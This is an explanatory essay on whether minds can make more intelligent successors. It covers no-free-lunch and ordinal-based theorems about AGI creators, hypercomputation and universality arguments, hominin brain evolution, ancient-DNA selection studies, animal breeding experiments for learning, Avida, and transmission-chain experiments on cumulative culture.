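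Wolpert and Macready considered methods of searching a finite set of candidates for one with a high score. They averaged each method's results over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. All methods that never try the same candidate twice have the same average result, so a clever method does no better on average than trying the candidates in a random order.

A small case shows why. Take four candidates, each either good or bad, which gives 16 possible assignments. A method that tries two candidates fails only if both are bad. That happens in 4 of the 16 assignments, so every such method succeeds in the other 12, whichever two it tries and even if it chooses the second after seeing the first. Seeing one candidate reveals nothing about the next, because the two match in exactly half of the assignments.

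Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks extended the argument from choosing a candidate to choosing a search method. Suppose blind guessing succeeds with probability p, and the available methods also succeed with probability p on average. Then at most a fraction p/q of the methods can succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise those methods alone would raise the average above p. If p is one in a million and q is one half, at most two methods in a million are that good, so picking one of them blindly is about as unlikely as guessing the answer blindly.

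The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if nothing makes some scores or methods more likely than others. In most possible assignments, similar candidates have unrelated scores, but in real problems their scores are usually related. A small change to a wing usually changes its lift slightly, and a chess program with slightly different weights usually plays slightly differently. A method that exploits such regularities will do better than chance wherever they exist. Wolpert wrote in a 2003 review of Dembski's *No Free Lunch* that its argument was too imprecise to call right or wrong. He and Macready also proved in 2005 that the equality does not hold in some kinds of self-play, where the aim is to produce a champion and some methods are better on average over all problems.

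Dembski can still fairly ask why the world has regularities at all, but that is a question about the origin of the universe, and a maker doesn't have to answer it. Someone who builds a better wing uses the regularities of air without having created them, and the maker of a successor can do the same. The conservation of information therefore doesn't rule out any of the three claims for makers who live in an orderly world and have a test that tracks what they want.

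The theorems do cast doubt on the idea that one learning method is best for everything. Hall (2007) discusses a closely related argument in *Self-improving AI*. Any learning system needs a bias towards some conclusions over others, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but restricts what it can learn. Some people conclude that a learning system must be either too limited or too slow to improve indefinitely. Hall replies that many learners with different biases can succeed where one gets stuck, because together they can search for a bias that fits some part of reality. If so, a long line of successors may have to change how it learns as well as what it knows.

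### Alexander's theorem

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, offers a proof about idealised artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that can attempt any reasonable, well-defined task. If a truthful AGI working alone creates another truthful AGI, and knows the new AGI's code and that it is truthful, then the creator scores higher than the new one on a certain measure of intelligence.

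The measure uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1 and so on. Alexander assigns ordinals to a family of programs that print programs. The family is the smallest one that includes every program whose outputs all belong to it. A program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

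| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | `End` | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | `Print('End')` | 2 |
| A loop that adds another `Print` each time round | All the programs above, and so on forever | ω |
| A program that prints the loop | The loop | ω + 1 |

An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program it knows to be in the family. Here, an AGI "knows" whatever it would list if told to spend eternity listing what it knows, plus everything that follows logically from what it knows. A truthful AGI knows only true things.

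Call the creator X and its creation Y. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing the largest members of the family it can find. Since Y is a program, there is some program P that prints the same list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write P by inserting that code into a program that simulates Y carrying out the order. X doesn't have to run P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on the list belongs to the family. It follows that P belongs too, and X knows this as well.
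4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than everything on Y's list, which makes it equal to Y's score. X's score is greater than the ordinal of every program that X knows to be in the family, including P. X therefore scores higher than Y.

No line of such creations can go on forever, because ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. A line that starts at ω + 1 could drop to ω, but the next step down must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, the line can last at most a million more generations. A line that starts at any other ordinal must also end. Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin law, the principle that no organism's descendants can go on reproducing from single parents forever.

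A more familiar case makes the result less surprising. Suppose a mathematician writes a theorem-proving program whose axioms she knows are true. She then knows that it will never prove a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the program can't prove this about itself if its axioms include enough arithmetic. She knows something the program can't prove simply because she is entitled to trust it, and the program may still prove more theorems in an hour than she does in her life.

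The theorem is about whether a creator can trust what it makes. An AGI that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same score, but it can't know that the copy is truthful. The theorem's conditions rule out creating an equal as well as a superior, so the theorem is not a specific obstacle to making something better.

Dropping either condition avoids the conclusion. Two AGIs can each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from each other. Neither knows the whole code, but if they trust each other, both can trust the result. Alexander says this may not help if the same AGI created both collaborators. If that creator could work out the code and truthfulness of their joint creation, it would still score higher than the joint creation. New collaborators therefore have to come from outside the family from time to time.

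The creator also doesn't have to know that its creation is truthful. Breeders and experimenters select whatever passes a test, which gives them evidence of reliability but not proof. Choosing the creation at random doesn't by itself avoid the theorem. If X knows that Y is truthful without knowing which of several candidates Y is, X must know that every candidate is truthful, so the theorem applies to all of them.

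Learning from the world is another way around the proof. In the proof, X predicts what Y would list without any outside input. If Y is going to learn from things X hasn't seen, X can no longer predict Y's list from its code alone.

Alexander answers the objection that Y might be too large for X to simulate by noting that X only has to write the simulation in step 2. But this means X gets credit for everything on P's list even if X could never run P, so the measure is far from ordinary ability. Alexander notes that Y may be faster and better than X at solving practical problems. Descendants might therefore seem to improve for many generations while their scores fell.

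He still thinks the measure captures something important. Anyone who knows a technique for reaching large ordinals can repeat it, so going much further requires a new idea. The scale also has no top that an AGI could reach. However, he accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score than intelligence. In the sense of intelligence used here, the theorem doesn't rule out an increase or its repetition across generations. It rules out an endless line of truthful AGIs in which each works alone and knows both the code of the next and that the next is truthful.

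### Machines of a higher class

The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has a different reason for thinking that successive machines will reach a ceiling. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, he objects that it is too coarse to say that intelligence is information processing. His argument against an intelligence explosion depends on a finer distinction between classes of machine.

An ordinary computer, however fast, can compute only what a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will stop or run forever. A hypothetical "super-Turing" machine could solve problems of this kind.

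In *The Singularity* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers replied to an article by Bringsjord in a symposium on Chalmers's work. As Chalmers reports it, Bringsjord argues that Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing machines, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI would never reach systems as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. Bringsjord adds that people are themselves above the Turing level, so AI could not even reach the human level.

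Chalmers's first reply alone defeats the main argument. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be at the Turing level and still differ enormously in intelligence. The argument gives no reason to think that people are near the top of that level, so machines may be able to be much more intelligent than people without exceeding it.

He also questions the claim that a Turing-level machine could never create a machine of the higher class. The mathematics covers a machine limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If physical processes beyond the Turing level exist, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might assemble a super-Turing machine from them, even though its own instructions were ordinary and it could not do the new machine's computations itself.

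Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are above the Turing level. If they are, the source of their ability is presumably natural, so engineers might be able to use it in machines too. Bringsjord's argument requires both that people have this ability and that engineers cannot reproduce it, and Chalmers finds no argument for the second claim.

A related argument uses the halting problem without any super-Turing machines. Mind Matters (2025) reports the computer scientist Winston Ewert's claim that an algorithm can only create an algorithm less sophisticated than itself. Mind Matters (2024) puts the argument in terms of "partial halting detectors", programs that can determine whether some, but not all, programs stop. On this view, building such a detector requires a more powerful one, so an AI could never build a detector slightly better than itself.

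This is false, as a standard construction shows. Suppose a detector D sometimes gives no answer about whether a program will stop, but never gives a wrong one. A program C can be written to run D on C's own code, stop if D answers "never stops", and run forever in every other case. D can't answer "never stops", because C would then stop, and it can't answer "stops", because C would then run forever. So D gives no answer, and C runs forever. Anyone who knows that D is never wrong can work this out and add the fact about C to D. The resulting detector answers one more question and is still never wrong.

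A simple program can apply this procedure to any such detector and then to the result, without end. Each gain is tiny and almost useless, so the example proves only that one very narrow ability can keep improving. It doesn't conflict with Alexander's theorem, because the detector improves while the person who knows that it is reliable stays ahead of it.

### If people can already understand anything

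The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people can create artificial minds but denies that such minds could be superior in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares people to computers. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. If minds are similar, a successor could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not have an idea that people were incapable of grasping.

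Hall reaches a similar conclusion from a slightly different starting point. He defines universality as a level of ability at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. A mind that can build its equal doesn't necessarily have universality, since both minds could stay at the same level forever. He also distinguishes universality from speed, because a faster computer of the same kind can't compute anything the slower one couldn't eventually compute.

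One piece of evidence against universality is that many animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Human learning may also have a limit, even if people can't see it. When Hall was writing, about a decade before AlphaZero, self-improving programs had repeatedly stopped improving. AlphaZero weakens that evidence, though superhuman chess isn't unlimited learning.

On the other side, Hall points out that if every search eventually stalled, evolution would have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way to make further progress possible. He also compares learning with eating. A small animal takes smaller bites than a large one, but it could eat the same food in time. People can't picture four-dimensional objects, yet they have found ways to represent them and work out their properties.

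Hall considers the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget, age and get stuck in their views, but science as a whole keeps going and replaces its theories. He sees no upper limit to what it can learn. He argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organise them as a scientific community, which would be universal.

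This is good evidence that communities can go far beyond their individual members, but weaker evidence that they can go on without limit. Science has grown rapidly for only a few centuries, and people can't list the explanations they have failed to think of. Hall suggests that the average person may be just below the universal level and research scientists above it. If such a threshold can fall between two people, it is hard to be confident that there isn't another above everyone.

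Keller (2026) gives a mathematical reason for doubt. No algorithm can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input, so no single algorithm covers every possible pattern. If a program could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from every function on the list. Hall knew about this kind of obstacle. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that he cites, covers all computable patterns only because no computer can carry it out exactly. He is reassured that computers can approximate it better and better. Keller's point counts against a universal learner with one fixed method, but it has less force against a learner that changes its methods in response to the world.

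Even if Deutsch and Hall are right, differences in speed and memory can be large. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on equally expensive hardware would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in one second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. His estimate assumes that hardware would keep improving at its historical rate, but the difference could be large even if the exact figure is wrong.

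Memory and speed also determine which problems anyone can solve in practice. Suppose a machine does a billion multiplications to choose one chess move. A person could in principle do the same calculation on paper, but at one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleep, it would take about 317 years. By the definition of intelligence used here, a machine that solves many more kinds of problem in the time available is more intelligent, even if a person could eventually follow everything it did.

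Universality therefore allows minds to make more intelligent successors, and allows this to repeat for as long as makers can add speed and memory or find better methods. Hall's version even supports repetition, since it defines a universal mind as one that can keep improving. He expects improvement to be slow at first, because it would take a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. Universality does rule out a successor with thoughts that people could never understand, however long they had. That may be less comforting than it sounds, because a person who needs fifty years to follow two weeks of a machine's work will never catch up with it.

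## Fossils, genomes and selection experiments

Intelligence has clearly increased over many generations in the human line, although formal arguments can't show this. Some people can do algebra, which the last common ancestor of people and chimpanzees could not, and no mind planned the change. Biologists study such increases by measuring fossil skulls, comparing DNA from people who lived at different times, and breeding animals for brain size or learning. Fossils cover millions of years, while breeding experiments rarely last more than a few dozen generations. In a breeding experiment, however, the experimenter can test the animals and decide which reproduce.

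### The growth of hominin brains

Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to them than to chimpanzees. The space inside a fossil skull gives a fairly good measure of brain volume. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts brain volume at about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, similar to that of a great ape, and at 1,350 to 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, so hominin brains roughly tripled in three million years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* starts with brains of around 350 cubic centimetres about seven million years ago, which makes the increase about fourfold.

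Even a tripling is very slow when measured in generations. Three million years contain about 120,000 generations of 25 years each, so the average gain was about 7.5 cubic millimetres per generation. Ordinary differences between parents and children are thousands of times larger, so nobody could have noticed the trend by comparing one generation with the next.

Researchers disagree about whether hominin brains grew gradually within each species, or whether each species stayed much the same while new ones with larger brains replaced it. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these possibilities using brain volumes from 285 fossils. The age, body weight and species of many fossils are uncertain, so the team made 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and paired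 them with 1,000 possible family trees.

Researchers found that later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. After allowing for body weight and ancestry, they found no separate trend over time from one species to another. The gains lasted because species with heavier bodies also had larger brains, so a new species did not return to a smaller brain for its size.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* takes the opposite view. It describes long periods in which brain size hardly changed, and argues that social pressures within species would have produced a smoother increase. It also argues that the current classification of hominins is inexact. If researchers mistake two species for one, the replacement of the first by the second will look like growth within a species. Püschel and colleagues repeated their analysis with other classifications and got similar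 results, which makes theirs the stronger case. If they are right, ordinary selection among the members of a population was enough to produce large brains, without a special event at the origin of each species.

They also found that brains grew faster in more recent species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reached a similar result by comparing four models of how hominin brains grew relative to bodies. The two models that let the pace of evolution change over time fitted best, and in the better of these the pace increased. One possible explanation is that larger brains made more culture possible, which in turn made larger brains more useful.

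This is probably the best biological evidence for accelerating growth, but it concerns brains rather than intelligence, and the growth did not continue. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that mean volume peaked at 1,499 cubic centimetres in the late Palaeolithic and has shrunk somewhat since. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decrease.

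The burdens of a large brain may explain why human brains stopped evolving to be larger. An adult's brain is about 2 per cent of body weight but uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A baby's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis, and most of the brain's growth happens after birth, while the child depends on other people for food and protection. According to the expensive tissue hypothesis, which *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* summarizes, a larger brain takes resources from other tissues and evolves only when its benefits outweigh that loss. Natural selection can therefore stop increasing intelligence long before it reaches any limit on how intelligent an animal could be.

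Brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, smaller than that of *Australopithecus*. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. Among living people, Pietschnig and colleagues found in a 2015 review that brain volume correlated with intelligence test scores at only about 0.24, so it accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in those scores. The organisation of the brain must matter a great deal, and we can learn little about it from a skull.

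### Selection in ancient DNA

DNA from old bones can reveal changes that skulls do not. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 modern people. They looked for variants that had become steadily more or less common because they affected how many descendants people left.

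Migration makes this difficult. If farmers move into a region and outnumber the hunters, variants already common among the farmers will become more common there even if they are useless. The researchers therefore predicted how common each variant should be from people's genetic relatedness, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. Variants associated with height today at first appeared to have changed enormously over time, with odds against chance of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to one, but after the correction for relatedness the trend was no longer distinguishable from chance.

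The researchers found 479 places in the genome that they judged more than 99 per cent likely to have been under selection. To study traits that depend on thousands of variants, they used polygenic scores. Geneticists build these scores by comparing the genomes of many living people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait, such as years of schooling. A person's score is the sum of their variants, each weighted by its estimated effect.

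Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 (standard error 0.13). Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. Dwarkesh Podcast interviewed David Reich, who led the research group, in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. The episode's summary rounds the rise up to roughly one standard deviation and places most of it between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago.

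The score captures only some of the reasons why people differ, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score doesn't mean that intelligence rose by the same amount. If the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in test results among living people, its correlation with those results is about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05). If the variants also had the same effects 10,000 years ago, the rise would correspond to about 2.5 IQ points (0.74 × 0.22 × 15) over some 400 generations. Variants that the score leaves out could make the real change larger or smaller.

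Akbari and colleagues checked the schooling result using effects estimated in East Asia, where traces of past migration in Europe could not have produced the pattern, and again found selection. They also used studies that compare members of the same family, which separate a variant's effect on a person from the effects of the home their parents provide. The trend remained but was weaker, and chance alone would produce one as strong roughly 2 or 3 per cent of the time. They found no sign of selection on variants associated with brain volume, which is another reason not to treat brain size as a measure of ability.

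These checks make it likely that selection favoured something, but they don't show that it favoured intelligence. The palaeoanthropologist Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomes the study but explains why a score based on living people may mean little in an ancient population. The variants in a score are often only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect the trait. Suppose nine in ten people with a marker today also have the variant that raises the trait. If people with the marker in the ancient population were no more likely than others to have that variant, a rise in the marker would not be evidence of a change in the trait.

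Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) urge great caution about comparing living groups by polygenic score in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, and several of their reasons also apply to ancient people. Existing studies have found only some of the relevant variants, and the rest may have changed differently. A score can also reflect differences in people's surroundings that happen to correlate with ancestry.

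Even a variant that affects a trait may do so only in certain conditions. If a variant increases schooling by helping people sit still through fifteen years of lessons, it can't have had that effect before there were schools. The psychologist Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, makes this objection to a writer who had used the study to support claims about race. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody could have measured schooling, household income or test results in the preliterate societies where most of the selection took place. They also found that many of the variants that raise these scores lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for reasons that had little to do with thinking.

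Hawks thinks the study supports a conclusion he and his colleagues reached in 2007, that human evolution has sped up in the last 40,000 years. Farming and new climates created new problems, and a population a hundred times larger produced far more new mutations for selection to work on. But in the ancient genomes, selection strengthened most clearly on traits related to immunity and metabolism, so faster evolution does not necessarily mean that intelligence increased faster.

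Selection can also reverse direction. Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the average polygenic score for schooling fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. The ancient rise of 0.63 over 1,000 decades averages 0.00063 per decade, so if the two scores are comparable, the Icelandic fall was about 16 times as fast.

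The fall totals only 0.08 standard deviations over eighty years, and test scores rose in many countries during the same century, so changes in people's surroundings can easily outweigh selection over such a short time. Selection can also act in different directions in different groups. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that it acted on education in opposite directions in men and women.

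### How much children gain from selected parents

Animal breeders have a simple equation for the effect of selection on the next generation:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents are above the population average, and R is how far their children are above it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences in a particular population and environment. Here it counts only genetic effects that add together, because parents do not reliably pass on effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

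Suppose a trait has an average of 100 and a heritability of 0.5. If each pair of parents averages 120, the parents are 20 points above average (S), and their children are 0.5 × 20 = 10 points above average (R), at 110. The children score lower than their parents because parents who score 120 have usually had some luck as well as good genes, and they pass on only the genes.

Many of the children still do better than their parents. If genetic effects simply add up, families share no environment and people otherwise mate at random, the variance among these children is

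15² × (1 − h⁴/2) = 225 × 0.875 ≈ 197

This gives a standard deviation of about 14. A score of 120 is therefore 0.71 standard deviations above the children's average, and about 24 per cent of the children score above 120.

In the whole population, without any selection, half of all children have a higher IQ than the average of their two parents, and about 30 per cent have a higher IQ than both. The population average stays at 100 because just as many children fall below both parents. So even though many children surpass their parents, this alone is no reason to expect the next generation to be more intelligent on average.

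A breeder has to select in every generation to keep raising the average. Choosing parents who average 20 points above their generation means breeding from a little over a fifth of it. If nothing else changed, the average would rise from 100 to 110, then 120, then 130. But selection tends to reduce the genetic differences it depends on. If heritability fell to 0.25, the same choice of parents would raise the average by only 5 points. New mutations can restore the differences, but usually much more slowly than a breeder removes them.

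### Breeding animals that learn better

In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began to breed rats for their performance in a maze. He started with 142 rats and counted how many times each one entered a blind alley in 19 runs. He then bred the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and those that made the most with each other. By the seventh generation the scores of the two lines hardly overlapped, and more selection separated them little further.

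In 1949 the psychologist Lloyd Searle showed that Tryon's "bright" and "dull" rats differed more narrowly than those names suggest. He gave both lines a range of other tests, and the bright rats were not better at everything. They worked harder for food, while the dull rats seemed to be afraid of the maze's mechanical parts. When the task was to escape from water, the dull rats did at least as well. Tryon had selected rats that were good at his maze, whatever the reason, so the maze was an external test but a poor measure of general learning ability.

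Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured foods on which to lay eggs, one of them made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both foods without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which food to avoid left more descendants. The experiment ran for 51 generations, and the selected populations clearly avoided the formerly bitter food from about the fifteenth. These flies also learned faster, remembered better, and did better with unfamiliar foods.

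According to *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites*, Mery and Kawecki's high-learning and low-learning flies came from the same base population, so the two lines began with the same genetic variants. In a later experiment, larvae from the high-learning lines competed less well for scarce food, so better learning brought a disadvantage even though the flies did not have to use it.

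Selection on learning doesn't always work. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, researchers tried to breed fruit flies that would learn better in a maze with smells. The flies' learning and memory did not change, but their climbing did. As with Tryon's rats, selection acted on a trait the experimenters had not meant to select.

Parasitic wasps gave a clearer result. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment in which female wasps laid eggs in hosts on either a yellow or a blue background. A day later, each wasp could choose between the two colours, and the researchers bred only from those that chose the colour they had been trained on. In four control lines, they treated the wasps the same way but chose the mothers at random. After ten generations, all four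 selected lines learned significantly better, while the control lines showed no consistent change. The controls show that the selected wasps learned better than their ancestors, not just better than wasps bred to learn poorly.

### Guppies with larger brains

Other researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains and then tested whether learning improved. They started with three populations, each with 75 breeding pairs, and produced one large-brained and one small-brained line from each. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains that they had to kill a guppy to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and kept the offspring of parents whose brains were especially large or small for their body length.

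The lines separated quickly. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9 per cent difference in relative brain size after two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6 per cent by the fourth. The difference therefore grew by about 4.5 percentage points in each of the first two generations and about 2.3 in each of the next two. It is hard to tell whether the gains kept shrinking, because the second paper gives about 12.5 per cent for the fifth generation, while *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* gives 15.4 per cent. The latter also reports an 11.9 per cent difference in the number of neurons.

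Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. They wrote the article to answer Healy and Rowe, who doubted that the result showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* that large-brained males were also quicker to learn the route through a maze to a female.

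The doubts are reasonable, because selection changed more than brain size. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, found that it also altered the fish's personality, making the large-brained fish more proactive. A bolder fish might explore a maze sooner without learning any better. The advantage also did not extend to every task. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the correct choice kept switching, and found no difference in learning strategies between large-brained and small-brained fish.

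In the original experiment, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. These trade-offs fit the expensive tissue hypothesis and suggest why wild guppies had not already evolved larger brains.

The guppy experiment compared fish bred for large brains with fish bred for small ones, and had no unselected line. The same difference in learning could have appeared if the small-brained lines got worse while the large-brained lines stayed the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that brain size and learning can change together, but weaker evidence that the large-brained fish learned better than their ancestors.

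### Evolution in a computer

The animals in all these experiments could already learn, and selection made them somewhat better at it. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how a complex ability could evolve from nothing, using a program called Avida. Its "organisms" are short computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time. Each run began with an organism that could copy itself but do no calculations. The researchers gave extra processing time to organisms that performed any of nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones.

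The hardest operation was to compare two strings of binary digits and report where they matched. It requires at least 19 instructions working together, so an organism is extremely unlikely to get it by chance in one step. Even so, 23 of 50 populations evolved it over roughly 16,000 generations, by combining and modifying parts that had earlier performed simpler operations. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared.

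The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only the hardest operation was rewarded, and none of them evolved it. As Ashby had argued, partial successes make an enormous difference in difficult searches. In the earlier runs, the researchers had made partial success possible by rewarding simpler operations, though they did not write the programs that performed them.

Avida shows more directly than fossils can that selection can build a complex ability over thousands of generations in organisms that have no foresight. But comparing binary digits is one narrow skill, and the populations given a problem with no rewarded intermediate steps did not solve it.

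### Makers that do not design

Hominin evolution shows that minds can repeatedly give rise to more capable minds, at least when the benefits of better thinking outweigh its drawbacks. It gives no reason to expect the gains to continue once they no longer do. Neither hominin evolution nor the breeding experiments show whether a mind can deliberately make one more intelligent than itself, since hominin parents did not design their children's brains and the breeders remained far more intelligent than their guppies and wasps.

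## Experiments on passing skills from person to person

People can pass on a skill directly, without the biological changes that breeding relies on, and a learner may improve it the same day. In cumulative culture, these improvements build up over many learners until the skill is better than one person could have invented alone. Researchers study this in the laboratory with transmission chains, in which people learn a task one after another and each person counts as a generation.

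Someone who folds ten paper aeroplanes in a row will probably get better with practice. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that a chain rules out practice as the explanation for improvement, because a different person makes each attempt and everyone has the same amount of time. Experimenters can also assign places in the chain at random, so that the tenth person is on average no cleverer than the first. If the tenth still does better, the likely reason is what the others passed on.

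### Paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers

In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) asked people either to fold a paper aeroplane that would fly as far as possible or to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each task had ten chains of ten people. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched the others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. Participants could talk to each other, and the finished planes and towers stayed on display with their measurements beside them.

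The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth planes 7.1 metres. Tower height rose from 34 to 53 centimetres, but it varied so much that the difference between first and tenth was barely significant, and only on a test that checked solely for an increase. Over all ten positions, results on both tasks clearly trended upward.

Other people then compared photographs of the planes. They rated planes from the same chain as more alike than planes from different chains, which suggests that participants copied each other. Late planes from different chains also resembled each other more than early ones did, as expected if several chains had found similar good designs.

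*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* objects that paper aeroplanes are an easy case, because most people have made one before and anyone can copy the fold marks. Children don't always manage even this kind of task. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, researchers expected chains of children to build on each other's ideas and end up with taller towers than children working alone, but found no such effect.

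Caldwell and Millen also didn't test anyone working alone for as long as a whole chain. The ten builders in a chain had fifty minutes in total, and one persistent person might have done just as well in that time. Their experiment therefore shows that successive people can improve a design, but not that the design went beyond what any of them could have achieved alone.

### A faster wheel

Derex and colleagues (2019) wanted a task that participants would not already know. They gave students in Lille a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things determine how long the wheel takes. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is off the axle in the right direction.

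The experiment had 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and, except for the first in the chain, could see the previous person's last two wheel settings and the speeds they produced. Part of each person's pay depended on how well the next person did. On their last attempt, people in the first generation averaged 124 metres an hour and people in the fifth averaged 146. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so over four handovers the chains made roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

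Participants also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Participants with a background in physics or engineering did no better than the others. Although the wheels had improved a great deal, later participants seemed to understand no better than the first ones what made a wheel fast.

In another 14 chains, participants also wrote an explanation for the next person, which made no noticeable difference to the speed of the wheels. Of the 56 people who inherited an explanation, 6 got one that covered both factors, 32 got one that covered a single factor, and 18 got an irrelevant one. People who had read only about keeping the weights close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an off-centre weight does and did worse on questions about it. Likewise,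 people who had read only about the centre of mass did worse on questions about the weights' distance from the axle.

Advice is sometimes more helpful. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026), people who started with a predecessor's solution or a rule of thumb did better than people who started with nothing. On the last attempt, those given a solution scored 547 and those given a rule of thumb scored 527, compared with 502 for those given nothing. But the experiment had only two generations, so it can't show whether a rule of thumb keeps helping or eventually holds learners back.

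Two other groups have repeated the wheel experiment and interpreted it differently. Osiurak and colleagues, in Lyon, concluded that improvement depends on people's ability to reason about physical objects. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) tested 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again, but the written explanations also improved over the first four generations, and better explanations went with faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to either wheel speed or explanation quality. Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

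This is a good reason to doubt that understanding stayed the same in Lille. It doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement, because people who had seen faster wheels may have found it easier to describe them. The Gothenburg chains also passed on explanations along with the settings, so the explanations may have improved in the same way as the wheels. The Lille students had some direction in their search, since they tended to put the centre of mass either on the axle or where it would help. Beverley's "Absolute Ignorance" would be an unfair description of them. They could improve a wheel further than they could explain it, but they probably needed some sense of what was worth trying.

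### Choosing whom to copy

Each wheel-builder inherited settings from one person, good or bad. Chains usually do better when learners can choose whom to learn from. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues with difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. Chains improved much more when each newcomer could learn from five people instead of one.

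Group size matters for similar reasons. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at preserving the skill of making the net, which smaller groups tended to lose. Suppose each learner has a one in four chance of learning to make the net. The chance that nobody learns is then 0.75², or 56 per cent, in a group of two, and 0.75¹⁶, or about 1 per cent, in a group of sixteen. Some anthropologists explain the loss of skills in small historical populations in the same way.

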